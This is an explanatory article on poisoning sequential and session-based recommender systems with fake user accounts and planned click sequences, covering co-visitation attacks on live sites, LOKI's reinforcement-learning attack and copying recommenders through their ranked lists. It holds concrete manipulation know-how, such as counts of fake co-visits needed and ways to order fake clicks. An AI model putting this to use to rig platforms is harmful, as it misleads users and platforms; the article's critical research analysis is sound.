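# Poisoning sequential and session-based recommenders with fake interaction sequences

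## How next-item recommenders learn from order

A recommender system is software that picks a handful of items from a catalogue of thousands or millions to show a visitor to a shop, video site or news page. Older systems ignore the order in which a person bought or watched things. A *sequential recommender* uses that order to predict the next item. The order is useful because a recent purchase can change what a person is likely to buy next. *BERT4Rec* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of someone who would not normally buy console accessories but may well buy extra controllers soon after buying a Nintendo Switch.

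Platforms train these models on the recorded behaviour of their users, some of whom may be fake. Anyone who can open accounts can carry out *data poisoning* by clicking through a planned list of items and waiting for the next round of training. The account is a *fake user*, its planned list of clicks or purchases is a *poisoning sequence*, the item the attacker hopes to push into other people's recommendations is the *target item*, and the retrained recommender is the *victim model*.

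Many sites don't have long histories for their visitors. A *session-based recommender* predicts the next click using only the current *session*, the sequence of clicks in a single visit. *Session-based Recommendations with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Hidasi, Karatzoglou and colleagues, 2015) explains that small shops and news sites often do not track visitors over time, cookies are unreliable, and many customers come only once or twice. The paper's main dataset, from an online shop, has 7,966,257 sessions and 31,637,239 clicks, so the recommender has only about four clicks per session to learn from.

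### From a history to training examples

Take a user who clicked a, then b, then c, then d. The history [a, b, c, d] becomes three small prediction exercises:

- given a, predict b
- given a, b, predict c
- given a, b, c, predict d

Li, Ren and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Attentive Session-based Recommendation*, split each session into prefixes and pair each prefix with the item that follows it. That item, which the model must predict, is the *label*. Kang and McAuley (2018), in *Self-Attentive Sequential Recommendation*, get the same examples in one pass by feeding in [a, b, c] and training the model to predict the shifted sequence [b, c, d]. Either way, a history of T items gives T − 1 examples, and every click except the first serves as a label exactly once.

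For each example, the model scores items, and training adjusts the model's weights to raise the label's score relative to the others. Li and colleagues use cross-entropy, which turns the scores of the whole catalogue into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the label. Because the probabilities sum to one, raising the label's probability slightly lowers the probability of every other item.

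### The recurrent models

GRU4Rec, the model of Hidasi and colleagues, is a recurrent neural network. It processes clicks one at a time and carries a vector, the hidden state, from each click to the next. At click k the update is

$$h_k = (1 - z_k)\,h_{k-1} + z_k\,\hat{h}_k$$

where $\hat{h}_k$ is a candidate state computed from the new click and the old state, and the gate $z_k$ fixes how much of the old state survives. The network turns the current state into scores for the next item, and the state goes back to zero when the session ends. Scoring a whole catalogue at every training step would cost too much, so Hidasi and colleagues process many sessions side by side and borrow the other sessions' items as *negatives*, wrong answers whose scores should end up below the label's. Popular items therefore turn up as negatives more often. This cuts against an attacker slightly, since a fake click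 that makes the target a label in one session also makes it a negative for the sessions next to it in the batch.

NARM, from Li and colleagues, keeps the recurrent network and adds *attention*, a weighted sum over the hidden states of all the clicks so far. Each click's weight depends on how well its state matches the latest one. Li and colleagues motivate this with the example of a shopper who is comparing shirts and opens a pair of suit trousers by accident. A plain recurrent model may then start recommending trousers and shoes, while attention can give the accidental click a low weight. On DIGINETICA, a public dataset of shopping sessions, NARM ranked the right item in its top 20 in 62.58% of cases, compared with 57.95% for an improved GRU4Rec. In the sessions whose weights Li and colleagues plotted, the heavily weighted clicks were often near the end.

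### The transformers

SASRec, the model of Kang and McAuley, uses attention instead of recurrence. It adds each item's vector to a vector for the item's position in the history, then compares every click with the earlier ones. A causal mask stops each position from drawing on later ones. *A Systematic Review and Replicability Study of BERT4Rec for Sequential Recommendation* (2022) explains that without the mask, the network could copy the answer from its input. The model scores an item by taking the dot product of its vector and the vector that summarises the history. Training compares the actual next item at each position with one random item from outside the user's history. SASRec keeps only the most recent 200 items on the MovieLens film ratings and 50 on Kang and McAuley's other datasets, so earlier clicks in a longer fake history have no effect on the model.

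A transformer depends less on the order of its input than one might expect. Kang and McAuley removed the position vectors, which they say makes the model ignore the order of past actions, although its prediction still comes from the position of the last click. NDCG@10, an accuracy score defined below, fell only from 0.5905 to 0.5772 on MovieLens and rose from 0.3142 to 0.3183 on the sparse Amazon Beauty data. But the experiment didn't change the training labels. Even a model that ignores the order of past actions is trained to predict the next one, and order matters to an attacker mostly through those labels.

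BERT4Rec, from Sun and colleagues, has a similar architecture but a different training task. It masks some items in the history and learns to predict them from the items on both sides. For example, [v1, v2, v3, v4, v5] might become [v1, mask, v3, mask, v5], with v2 and v4 as the labels. Sun and colleagues tuned the share of masked items for each dataset, from 20% on MovieLens to 60% on Beauty. Because this task differs from predicting the next item, they also train on examples that mask only the last item. At test time, they append a mask to the end of the history and use the model's prediction for that position.

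Sun and colleagues reported that BERT4Rec was more accurate than SASRec on all four of their datasets. The replicability study found that later papers disagreed about which model is better, and described masking as only loosely connected to next-item prediction. Neither model is obsolete. For example, *When Transformers Meet Recommenders* (2025), which combines a recommender with a large language model, still uses SASRec to encode the interaction history. Some newer systems instead generate a short code, called a semantic ID, for the next item.

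### Where the target sits

Suppose a fake user can make only three clicks, on items a and b and the target item t. The histories [a, b, t] and [t, a, b] contain the same items. They are the same data to a recommender that ignores order, such as classic matrix factorisation, but very different data to a sequential recommender.

| Fake history | Left-to-right examples | Masked examples, hiding one item |
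|---|---|---|
| [a, b, t] | a → b; a, b → **t** | [_, b, t] → a; [a, _, t] → b; [a, b, _] → **t** |
| [t, a, b] | t → a; t, a → b | [_, a, b] → **t**; [t, _, b] → a; [t, a, _] → b |

In left-to-right training, which GRU4Rec, NARM and SASRec all use, the first history makes t a label once, which raises t's score for people who have just clicked a and b. The second history never makes t a label. It trains the model to recommend a and b to people who have already clicked t. Under cross-entropy, it also slightly lowers t's score, because t is a wrong answer in both of the training examples it produces. SASRec uses the same item vector for input and scoring, so using t as context also shifts its score, though not in a direction the attacker has chosen.

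Masked training reduces the difference because any position can become a label. With 20% of items hidden, 100 passes over the data hide each position about 20 times, so t becomes a label about that often wherever it appears in the sequence. Even when t comes first, the example [_, a, b] → t ties it to a and b.

It doesn't remove the difference, though. That example trains the model to fill a gap before a and b, while a live recommendation fills one after them, and the position vectors distinguish the two cases. The association probably weakens from one gap to the other, but how much has to be tested. The extra examples that hide only the last item also help promote t in [a, b, t], but not in [t, a, b].

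### The attacker's goal, knowledge and budget

Attackers usually try to get one item into as many users' recommendation lists as possible, which is called targeted promotion. They might instead try to demote a rival's item or make recommendations worse for everyone, but most research on sequential models concerns promotion.

Assumptions about what the attacker knows vary. *Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (Yue, He and colleagues, 2021) sets the strictest conditions. The attacker usually knows the type of model but has none of the real training data, not even item popularity, and can only submit a limited number of histories and collect the ranked list returned for each. *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation* (Zhao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) lets the attacker collect histories that some users publish, such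 as product reviews on Amazon, but not know the architecture. Both are forms of *black-box access*, in which the attacker can see recommendations but not the model's weights or code.

The budget is normally a *fake-user ratio*, the number of fake users divided by the number of real ones. Both papers use 1%. For Yue and colleagues, that meant 60 accounts on MovieLens-1M, 402 on Beauty and 3,345 on data from the games shop Steam. It would be hard to register and run 3,345 accounts unnoticed.

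The ratio can also understate the volume of fake data, because fake users may have much longer histories than real ones. The average history in the Beauty dataset has about nine items. If each of the 402 fake users fills all 50 positions that the models allow there, 1% of the users adds over 20,000 clicks, between 5 and 6% of the genuine total.

### A problem with a training run inside it

Let $U$ be the real users and $s_u$ the history of user $u$, and let $S$ be all the real histories together. The attacker chooses a set $F$ of fake ones. Adding a budget $\varepsilon$ to the formulation of Yue and colleagues gives

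$$\max_{F}\ \sum_{u \in U} E_t\big(f_{\theta^*}(s_u)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\text{rec}}(\theta;\, S \cup F), \qquad |F| \le \varepsilon\,|U|$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the recommender with weights $\theta$, $L_{\text{rec}}$ is its ordinary training loss, and $E_t$ measures how prominently the target appears in a user's list. In the inner problem, the platform trains its model as usual on real and fake data together. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the fake data $F$ so that this training gives the target the prominence the attacker wants. Researchers call this a two-level, or *bi-level*, problem.

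Choosing good fake sequences $F$ is hard for several reasons. The most obvious is that measuring exactly how good one choice is requires retraining the recommender. There are also far too many choices to try. With the 54,542 items in the Beauty dataset and 50 positions to fill, a single fake user has about 10^237 possible histories.

The standard approach in machine learning is to follow gradients, but item numbers are discrete, so an attacker can't adjust a fake click by a small amount. Differentiating through the retraining step also takes a lot of computation. One earlier attack needed the second derivatives of the training loss, which Yue and colleagues consider impractical to compute for recurrent networks and transformers. The natural measure of success, whether the target appears in a user's top ten, is also hard to optimize because a small improvement in the target's score usually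 leaves the result unchanged.

The attacker also has neither $\theta$ nor most of $S$. Zhao and colleagues call direct optimisation infeasible because choosing all the fake histories is NP-hard and the attacker lacks real users' recommendation lists.

In practice, attackers solve an easier problem and hope that the solution transfers to the victim. They replace the victim with a *surrogate model*, trained on public histories or on the victim's outputs in response to queries. Training on the victim's outputs is called *model extraction*, and Agreement@K measures how close the copy is by the share of top-K items that the two models have in common. Attackers also replace the yes-or-no measure of exposure with a smooth one, typically the target's score relative to the other items. Both substitutions make the attacker's problem differ from the real one, so a poisoning result is much stronger evidence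 when the experiment retrains the actual victim on the fake data and measures the effect.

### Profile pollution is a different attack

Papers often test poisoning alongside *profile pollution*, in which the attacker adds items to a real user's history to change that user's recommendations. In the notation of Yue and colleagues, the attacker looks for items $z$ to add to an existing history $x$ that maximise $E_t(f([x; z]))$, where $[x; z]$ is $x$ followed by $z$. The model's weights stay fixed and only the input changes, so there is no inner training problem to solve.

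This makes pollution much easier to compute, but the attacker has to act inside each victim's account, through malware on the user's device or a forged web request. Poisoning requires only accounts that the attacker can freely register, and when it works it can affect every user of the retrained model. A high score for pollution therefore doesn't show that a platform is easy to poison.

### Scoring an attack

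*HR@K*, the hit rate, is the share of users whose top K recommendations contain a given item. To measure accuracy, researchers typically hold back each user's last real click and check whether it appears in the top K. To measure an attack, they check for the target item instead, which is how Zhao and colleagues define HR@K. One table can contain both measures, and a successful, hard-to-detect attack raises the target's hit rate while leaving accuracy about the same.

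*NDCG@K* gives more credit for higher places. With one item to look for, at rank r, it is

$$\text{NDCG@}K = \frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)} \ \text{ if } r \le K, \quad \text{and } 0 \text{ otherwise,}$$

averaged over users. First place earns 1, third place 0.5 and tenth place about 0.29.

Neither formula specifies which items the right answer is ranked against. Hidasi and colleagues ranked all 37,483 items in their shop data. Ranking every item can take a lot of computation. *Widespread Flaws in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* (2023) describes a dataset on which a single test needs 887,369 lists of 172,756 items each. Kang and McAuley reduced the computation by ranking the right answer against 100 randomly chosen items, and Yue and colleagues did the same, so "top ten" in their results means the top ten of 101.

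HR@10 computed against a sample of items is a different quantity from HR@10 computed over the full catalog. According to *Improved Estimation of Ranks for Learning Item Recommenders with Negative Sampling* (2024), the number of sampled items that rank above the right one follows a binomial distribution whose probability is determined by the item's true rank. For example, a target ranked 1,000th among Beauty's 54,542 items is too far down the list for users to see, but on average fewer than two of 100 random items score higher, so it almost always makes the sampled top ten. At rank 5,000 it still does so about 56% of the time, and at rank 20,000 almost never. An attack that lifted its target from 20,000th to 5,000th place for every user would therefore raise the sampled HR@10 from roughly zero to 0.56, even though no user would see the item.

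The way the 100 negatives are chosen also affects the score. On the same MovieLens-1M data, SASRec has an HR@10 of 0.8245 in Kang and McAuley's paper, which samples negatives uniformly at random, and 0.6629 in the paper by Sun and colleagues, which samples popular items more often. For a baseline that recommends the most popular items, HR@10 drops from 0.4329 to 0.1358.

Sampling can also distort comparisons between recommenders, because it may not inflate all scores equally. Krichene and Rendle, in *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation (Extended Abstract)*, show that sampled scores can reverse which of two recommenders is better, even on average over many samples. Dallmann, Zoller and Hotho (2021), in *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation*, tested a GRU model, NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec on five datasets. On all five, both kinds of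 sampling ordered the models differently from the full ranking. Statistical corrections exist, but Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Reliable Item Sampling for Recommendation Evaluation*, warn that the errors of basic item sampling can remain substantial when K is small. This matters for measuring promotion attacks, which target the first few places in the ranking.

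## Fake co-visits and planned click sequences, 2017 to 2020

The earliest attack in this line of research made almost no use of the order of visits. In *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, Yang, Gong and Cai (2017) studied the lists that websites show under headings such as "People who viewed this also viewed". A site can build these lists by counting *co-visits*, which occur when one person visits two items, usually in the same browser session. It then recommends the items that have the most co-visits with the current item, after correcting for popularity. An attacker can promote a target item by repeatedly opening its page together with other items' pages.

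By 2020, researchers were training software to plan each fake user's clicks one at a time, making the order of clicks part of the attack. The results became harder to judge because the evidence now came from experiments on datasets instead of live websites.

### Counting visits in pairs

Let $w_i$ be the number of visits to item i and $w_{ij}$ the number of co-visits of i and j. The site scores the similarity of the two items as

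$$s_{ij} = \frac{w_{ij}}{f(w_i, w_j)}$$

where the division stops very popular items from topping every list. According to Yang and colleagues, YouTube's published design divided by the product $w_i w_j$ and Amazon's by its square root. YouTube also left out items with fewer than a minimum number of visits, τ.

The attacker picks some *anchor items*, whose lists the target should enter, and runs a script that repeatedly visits an anchor and the target together. To reach the top k places in anchor j's list, the target t has to overtake the item now in k-th place, here called c. If the site divides by the product, m fake co-visits are enough when

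$$\frac{w_{jt} + m}{(w_j + m)(w_t + m)} > \frac{w_{jc}}{(w_j + m)\,w_c}$$

The anchor's own popularity cancels, which leaves

$$m\left(1 - \frac{w_{jc}}{w_c}\right) > \frac{w_t\,w_{jc}}{w_c} - w_{jt}$$

Suppose the target has 1,000 visits, none of them shared with the anchor, and c has 2,000 visits, 100 of them shared with the anchor. Then $w_{jc}/w_c$ is 0.05 and the attacker needs 53 fake co-visits. A new item can be even easier to promote because all of its visits are co-visits with its first anchor. It beats c almost automatically, so the attacker only has to bring it up to the minimum τ.

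The attacker also has to decide which anchors are worth the effort. Yang and colleagues give each possible anchor a value $p_j$, its share of all past visits to the site, and a price $m_j$, the number of fake co-visits it requires. With a total budget of m, the attacker solves

$$\max \sum_j a_j\,p_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j a_j\,m_j \le m, \qquad a_j \in \{0, 1\}$$

where $a_j = 1$ means that the attacker uses anchor j. Yang and colleagues treat this as a linear programme. With yes-or-no choices it is strictly a knapsack problem, but the difference is small when each anchor takes up only a little of the budget.

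The best anchors offer many visits for each fake co-visit, and they need not be the most popular items on the site. On a simulated site with 100,000 items, Yang and colleagues found that choosing anchors in order of popularity or at random did substantially worse than optimising the choice. Later work nevertheless implemented the co-visitation attack by pairing target items with popular ones.

Solving the problem exactly requires the site's co-visit counts, which outsiders don't have. An attacker who sees only the recommendation lists can guess each item's popularity from public information such as review counts, inject some co-visits, and correct the guess if the target enters a list earlier or later than expected. In the simulation, this attacker gained almost a third of the exposure possible with full knowledge.

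### Three weeks on live websites

Yang and colleagues then attacked YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn. They spent about a week estimating the missing numbers and three weeks injecting co-visits from one server, which they disguised with a VPN costing about $10 a month. On YouTube, their script made about 2,400 fake co-visits every 12 hours and played each video for about three minutes so the visit would count.

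After three weeks, each of the 20 YouTube videos that Yang and colleagues promoted appeared on average in the recommendation lists of more than 200 anchor videos, which together had over 600,000 views. The attack worked on more than half of the anchors they chose. They considered only fairly obscure anchors, with 500 to 10,000 views each, because the most popular videos would have needed more computing power.

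The other sites were harder to attack. The average target entered the lists of more than 20 restaurants on Yelp and about 15 profiles on LinkedIn. eBay gave much more weight to visits from registered users, so Yang and colleagues opened ten accounts there by hand. Amazon replaced its view-based lists with purchase-based ones once an item had sold about five times, and faking purchases would have cost money.

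They also tested personal recommendations on YouTube. They registered 25 accounts to act as victims, had them watch and like videos and subscribe to channels, and used the public likes and subscriptions as anchors. The share of these accounts that were recommended the target video grew with the number of fake co-visits.

This is strong evidence that fake visits could change real recommendations, and the attack had to get past whatever filters the five companies were running. But it only covers the sites as they were in 2017. YouTube had already described a newer recommender that used deep learning, and Yang and colleagues left open whether their attack would work on it.

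### What a pair count leaves out

Co-visit counts are symmetric ($w_{ij} = w_{ji}$), so visiting an anchor $a$ and then the target $t$ adds as much to the count as visiting $t$ and then $a$. In a left-to-right sequential recommender, only visiting $a$ before $t$ promotes $t$. If a script opens the two pages in random order and each pair forms its own session, about half of the sessions promote $a$ instead.

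Pair counts also don't capture longer histories. If people tend to buy t after buying first a and then b, the counts record a with t and b with t separately, but not the combination. Recurrent networks and transformers can learn from the combination, so an attacker who wants to exploit it has to plan a whole poisoning sequence.

### PoisonRec learns from the victim

*PoisonRec* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) used *reinforcement learning* to plan the fake behaviour. In this method, a program called the *agent* tries out actions and gradually shifts towards those that earn a higher numerical reward. PoisonRec's agent injects fake behaviour into the recommender, receives a reward that depends on how the recommendations change, and adjusts its next attempt. The attacker doesn't need to know what kind of model the recommender uses. Song and colleagues tested the attack on eight recommendation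 algorithms and four datasets.

A large catalogue makes this kind of learning difficult because the agent has thousands of items to choose from at each click and will never try most of them. Song and colleagues therefore arranged the items in a binary tree, where the agent reaches an item by repeatedly choosing between two branches. Reaching an item in a catalogue of 12,000 takes about 14 choices.

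Getting feedback is a bigger problem, because poisoning has no effect until the victim retrains. The agent can learn from an attempt only after that. Researchers can retrain their own model at any time, but a real attacker has to wait for the platform. If the platform retrains once a day, 1,000 rounds of learning take almost three years. Failed attempts would also stay in the platform's records, where they would affect later rounds and might expose the fake accounts.

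### LOKI trains on a simulator instead

Zhang, Li and colleagues designed LOKI, the attack in *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (2020), around this problem. They assume that the attacker can't make the platform retrain, doesn't know when it will retrain, and gets only a little feedback from it. LOKI also trains an agent by reinforcement learning, but uses recommenders that the attacker has trained locally.

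These surrogate models make up what Zhang and colleagues call a *recommender simulator*. The attacker trains M different recommenders on the platform's activity log and combines their rankings:

$$\text{score}(i) = -\frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m \cdot \text{rank}_m(i)$$

Here $\text{rank}_m(i)$ is item i's position in model m's list, and $w_m$ is that model's weight. With two models of weight 1, an item ranked 3rd in one list and 9th in the other scores −6, which puts it below an item ranked 5th in both, which scores −5. The attacker hopes that fake histories that work against several different models will also work against a victim model the attacker has never seen.

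Ideally, the attacker would use the limited feedback to choose weights that make the simulator behave like the victim. But Zhang and colleagues set the weights by hand in the part of LOKI that trains the agent. The agent's reward also averages changes in the models' scores rather than in their ranks. The formula above therefore describes how the simulator makes recommendations, and has no direct role in teaching the agent what to click.

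### Estimating the effect of a fake click

The agent needs a reward for each of the many sequences it tries, and retraining even the attacker's own models every time would be too slow. LOKI instead uses an *influence function*, a statistical tool that estimates how a trained model would change if its training data changed slightly.

Let $\hat{\theta}$ be the weights that minimise the average loss over the N genuine training examples. Now add a fake example $z_\delta$ with a small weight ε. The new weights minimise

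$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i; \theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_\delta; \theta)$$

At a minimum, the gradient is zero. The fake example adds $\epsilon \nabla_\theta L(z_\delta; \hat{\theta})$ to the gradient, so the weights have to shift by some $\Delta\theta$ that cancels this addition. A small shift changes the gradient of the genuine loss by about $H \Delta\theta$, where H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Setting the total to zero gives

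$$\Delta\theta \approx -\epsilon\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_\delta; \hat{\theta})$$

The attacker cares about the weights only because they determine $f(u, t)$, the score of target item t for user u. By the chain rule, the score changes at the rate

$$\frac{d f(u,t)}{d\epsilon} \approx -\,\nabla_\theta f(u,t)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_\delta; \hat{\theta})$$

The last factor, $\nabla_\theta L(z_\delta; \hat{\theta})$, is the direction in weight space that increases the loss on the fake example fastest. The minus sign appears because training moves the weights in the opposite direction.

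The inverse Hessian, $H^{-1}$, shrinks the shift in the weights along directions that would worsen the model's predictions on many real examples, and leaves a larger shift where the real data barely constrain the model. So a fake click on an obscure item will usually move that item's weights further than a fake click on a bestseller would move the bestseller's.

The first factor, $\nabla_\theta f(u,t)$, measures which changes to the weights would raise the target's score for this user. A fake example can change the model a lot and still be useless to the attacker if it changes weights that have little effect on that score. The product is large and positive only when training on the fake example moves the weights in a direction that raises the target's score.

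For a made-up model with a single weight, suppose the Hessian is 2, the gradient of the fake example's loss is −0.6 and the slope of the target's score is 0.5. The formula gives −0.5 × ½ × (−0.6) = 0.15. Zhang and colleagues set ε to about 1/N for one added example, so with 100,000 genuine examples, one fake click would raise the score by 0.0000015, and 10,000 identical clicks would raise it by an estimated 0.015.

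The last of those numbers is probably too high. The formula evaluates every fake example as if it were the only one, but once the model has learned from a few thousand copies that t follows a, it already predicts t well and further copies change it less. Zhang and colleagues justify the small ε by the large number of users in recommendation data, which is reasonable for one fake example but much less so for thousands together. They don't compare the estimates with actual retraining results, so there's no way to tell how often the influence function ranks the better of two sequences higher.

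Fake users add another complication when a model stores a vector for every user, as both models in the experiments do. A new account has no vector in the model trained on clean data, so the attacker has to make one up before calculating any gradient for it.

### Can deep models afford the Hessian?

The Hessian has one row and one column for every weight in the model. A simple model that stores 64 numbers for each of the 22,363 users and 12,101 items in Zhang and colleagues' data has about 2.2 million weights, so its Hessian has almost 5 trillion entries. At four bytes each, they would fill nearly 20 terabytes.

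LOKI approximates $H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L$ by repeatedly computing the product of the Hessian $H$ and a vector, without writing out the matrix. Zhang and colleagues still describe the inverse Hessian as the main computational bottleneck, and Yue and colleagues consider this kind of computation impractical for deep models.

This objection is convincing if the attacker repeats the whole calculation for every fake example, as Zhang and colleagues describe. But the reward is always a weighted average over the same target users and items, and neither $\nabla_\theta f$ nor H depends on the fake example. An attacker could therefore average the $\nabla_\theta f$ vectors, multiply the result by $H^{-1}$ once for each surrogate, and store the product. Each new fake example would then need only one ordinary gradient and a dot product.

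Making the estimates accurate would be harder, because the derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum where the Hessian is invertible, and deep networks usually don't meet this condition. The estimates might still be good enough to guide an agent, but the 2020 experiments don't show whether they are, because neither victim was a neural network.

### How the agent builds a sequence

LOKI's agent chooses a group of items, and the attack then draws a random item from that group. One group contains all the target items and another contains everything the target users have already selected. Zhang and colleagues form the remaining groups by extracting a feature vector for each item with matrix factorisation and sorting the items into c clusters with k-means.

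The grouping reduces the number of possible 15-click sequences from about 10^61, with 12,101 separate items, to about 10^16, with ten clusters and the two special groups. Zhang and colleagues argue that learning a strategy for every item is unnecessary because a fake history doesn't have to follow an exact pattern.

But the grouping also gives the agent much coarser control over order. The agent can learn to click something from the target users' histories and then a target item, but it can't learn to click one particular shampoo just before one particular conditioner. Sequential recommenders learn from such specific pairs, which occur in LOKI's sequences only by chance.

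To choose the next group, LOKI uses a *deep Q-network*, a neural network that estimates how much reward the agent will collect in total if it takes a given action now. The state is the list of groups chosen so far. A GRU, the same kind of recurrent unit as in GRU4Rec, turns this list into a vector, and a final layer converts the vector into one estimate for each group. In the standard version of the method, training moves each estimate towards

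$$r_t + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1}, a)$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for the current step, $s_{t+1}$ is the state after it, and $Q(s_{t+1}, a)$ is the estimated total reward for choosing group a next. The discount factor γ determines how much future rewards count. An early click can therefore receive credit for setting up a later one, which an attack on isolated pairs can't arrange.

In each training step, the agent usually picks the group with the highest estimate but occasionally picks one at random, so that it keeps exploring. The attack draws an item from that group and computes the reward with the influence function. The agent stores the state, action, reward and next state in a memory, then draws a stored step from the memory and uses it to update the network.

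The reward does little to encourage variety among the agent's fake users. Each estimate comes from the clean model, so a pattern's estimated reward stays the same however often the agent repeats it. The random draw within each group is probably what keeps the fake histories from being near copies of each other.

### The experiment on Amazon Beauty

Zhang and colleagues tested LOKI on a version of the Amazon Beauty reviews with 22,363 users, 12,101 items and 146,031 recorded actions. They chose 20 target items and 20 target users. They measured the *display rate*, the share of target users whose top ten recommendations include a given target item, averaged over the target items. This resembles HR@10 for the target item but counts only the 20 target users.

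They attacked two recommenders, BPRMF and FPMC. BPRMF is a matrix factorisation model that does not use the order of a user's actions. FPMC combines matrix factorisation with a Markov chain, so it uses both the user's long-term taste and the step from one item to the next. The main comparison used a fake-user ratio of 3% and 15 actions per fake user.

LOKI reached a display rate of 0.055 on FPMC. Averaged over the two victims, its display rate was more than eight times that of the best simple attack. It also stayed ahead when Zhang and colleagues reduced the ratio to 1% or 0.5%, or the number of actions to 10 or 5.

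The budget was bigger than 3% makes it sound:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fake accounts | 3% of 22,363 | about 671 |
| Fake actions | 671 × 15 | about 10,060 |
| Compared with the whole log | 10,060 / 146,031 | about 7% |
| Fake accounts per target user | 671 / 20 | about 34 |

Even 7% may be too low, because Zhang and colleagues hold back the last two actions of every real user for validation and testing. If the total of 146,031 includes those actions, about 101,300 real actions remain for training, and the fake actions equal almost 10% of them.

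The attack had little measured effect for its size. A display rate of 0.055 corresponds to 22 of the 400 combinations of a target user and a target item, so the attacker used 671 accounts to put target items into about 22 places in the lists of 20 people. The attack may have influenced many other users too, but the display rate covers only these 20. With so few users and items, the result could also depend heavily on which ones Zhang and colleagues picked, and they don't report how much it varies with that choice.

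### What did LOKI beat?

The factor of eight depends on a comparison with weak baselines. In Random, each fake user clicks on a mix of target items and random other items. In Popular, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a variant of the 2017 co-visitation attack, fake users visit the targets together with popular items. Yang and colleagues had already found that popularity was a poor way to choose anchors. Their optimised version wouldn't carry over directly, though, because it needs item-to-item lists that BPRMF and FPMC don't produce.

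LOKI also had better information than either of them. One of its groups consists of items the target users have already selected, so the agent can connect the target items to those users' tastes from the start. Zhang and colleagues attribute Popular's poor results to its use of popular items regardless of whether they match what the target users like. They didn't test a simple attack that pairs the target items with items from the target users' histories, so we can't tell how much of LOKI's advantage over Popular comes from planning with reinforcement learning and how much from better information.

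The experiment is little evidence about the effect of click order either. LOKI also performed best on BPRMF, where order can't make any difference, so its success there must have come from the choice of items. Its lead was larger on FPMC, and Zhang and colleagues say this is because more advanced models can learn the complex patterns LOKI creates. They may be right, but models can differ in vulnerability for many reasons. FPMC's sequential part also uses only the previous step when users buy one item at a time, so it could learn at most from neighbouring clicks in a 15-click sequence. Shuffling LOKI's fake histories and attacking FPMC again would have tested directly whether order mattered.

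### Two datasets and four models, or one and two?

In the abstract, Zhang and colleagues promise extensive experiments on two datasets and four recommendation models. The body of the paper reports results for only one dataset, Amazon Beauty, and two models, BPRMF and FPMC. The version published in the conference proceedings has the same mismatch, so it isn't limited to an early draft. The 2020 paper shouldn't be cited for results on four models.

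Three years later, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) published a longer version, *LOKI*. They report experiments on multiple datasets and four models, discuss which users and items are especially vulnerable, and evaluate anomaly detection as a defence.

It's also unclear how blind the 2020 attack was. Zhang and colleagues say they follow a leave-one-out strategy, which would normally mean building the simulator from every model except the victim. But in the next sentence they say they use one model as the target and "the aggregation of all the methods" as the simulator. Taken literally, this means the simulator would include a surrogate of the victim's own model type. That surrogate and the victim would also be trained on the same activity log, so the surrogate would be close to a copy of the victim.

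On the other reading, LOKI leaves the victim model out of its ensemble. Because the experiment has only two models, this leaves a single surrogate and nothing to average. BPRMF would stand in for FPMC, and FPMC for BPRMF. That would be a fairer test of whether fake histories transfer to an unfamiliar model, but it wouldn't test the ensemble that is supposed to make them transfer. On either reading, the results give little evidence of how well the attack would work against a type of recommender the attacker hadn't considered.

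### Hiding 671 accounts

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the platform's operators would not notice the injection, because a histogram of users' history lengths looks similar before and after the attack. But the histogram covers all users, and only 3% of them are fake, so it was unlikely to change much. It is a weak test even of length, since it does not reveal that the fake users have 15 actions each when the average real user has 6.5.

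Platforms can check much more than length. The average item in the data appears in 12 actions. If every fake user clicked on just one of the 20 target items, each target would gain about 34 clicks, almost three times the average item's total. Platforms can easily look for such a sudden rise in a few obscure products, and Yang and colleagues suggested in 2017 that sites watch for unpopular items that suddenly gain many co-visits. Researchers have since developed detectors for the fake sequences themselves.

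### The activity log

LOKI's most demanding assumption is that the attacker can read every user's full activity history. The surrogates train on these histories, the Hessian in the influence function depends on them, and one of the item groups comes from the target users' records. An attacker might be able to collect the Beauty dataset's actions, because they come from public reviews. But a shop that trains on clicks and purchases keeps those records private, so an attacker would first have to break into the company's systems. In 2021, Yue and colleagues poisoned recommenders without any real user data.

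## Copying a recommender through its ranked lists, 2021 to 2026

Yue and colleagues used the recommender's own output in place of the private activity log that LOKI relied on. The attacker submits invented histories to the recommender and trains a surrogate model to return the same ranked lists. Researchers had already used this kind of *model extraction* on image and text classifiers.

Recommenders looked harder to copy than text classifiers because their lists show the order of the items but not the underlying probabilities, and because an attacker can't easily find substitute inputs. Someone copying a text classifier can use sentences from Wikipedia as inputs, since all text models for a language process the same words. But every shop has its own catalogue, so purchase histories from one shop can't be used as inputs to another shop's recommender.

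An attacker can make up for this by using the sequential recommender itself to generate inputs. The items at the top of a list tend to be ones that followed similar histories in the training data. The attacker can pick one of them, add it to the history and query the recommender again. Starting from one item, 49 rounds produce a 50-item history in which each new item plausibly follows the ones before it. This is called *autoregressive generation*, and language models use it to produce text that resembles their training data.

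An attacker can't use this loop on a classic matrix factorisation model, because the model looks up a stored vector for each user instead of reading a list of items. Yue and colleagues left such models to future work. Wang, Song and colleagues have since worked on copying recommenders more generally in *Data-Free Model Extraction for Black-box Recommender Systems via Graph Convolutions* (2025), and they name the surrogate's poor generalisation as one of two main obstacles.

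### Random and autoregressive queries

Yue and colleagues compared two ways of inventing histories. For *random* queries, the attacker draws every item uniformly from the catalogue. For *autoregressive* queries, the attacker draws only the first item that way, then picks each later item from the list the recommender returns for the sequence so far. If the first item is a shampoo, the attacker submits [shampoo], receives the top 100 items, and draws one, perhaps a conditioner ranked 14th. The attacker then submits [shampoo, conditioner] and draws the third item from the new list. Favouring higher-ranked items worked about as well as drawing uniformly from the list. Always taking the top-ranked item would produce much less varied data, since each starting item would lead to only one sequence.

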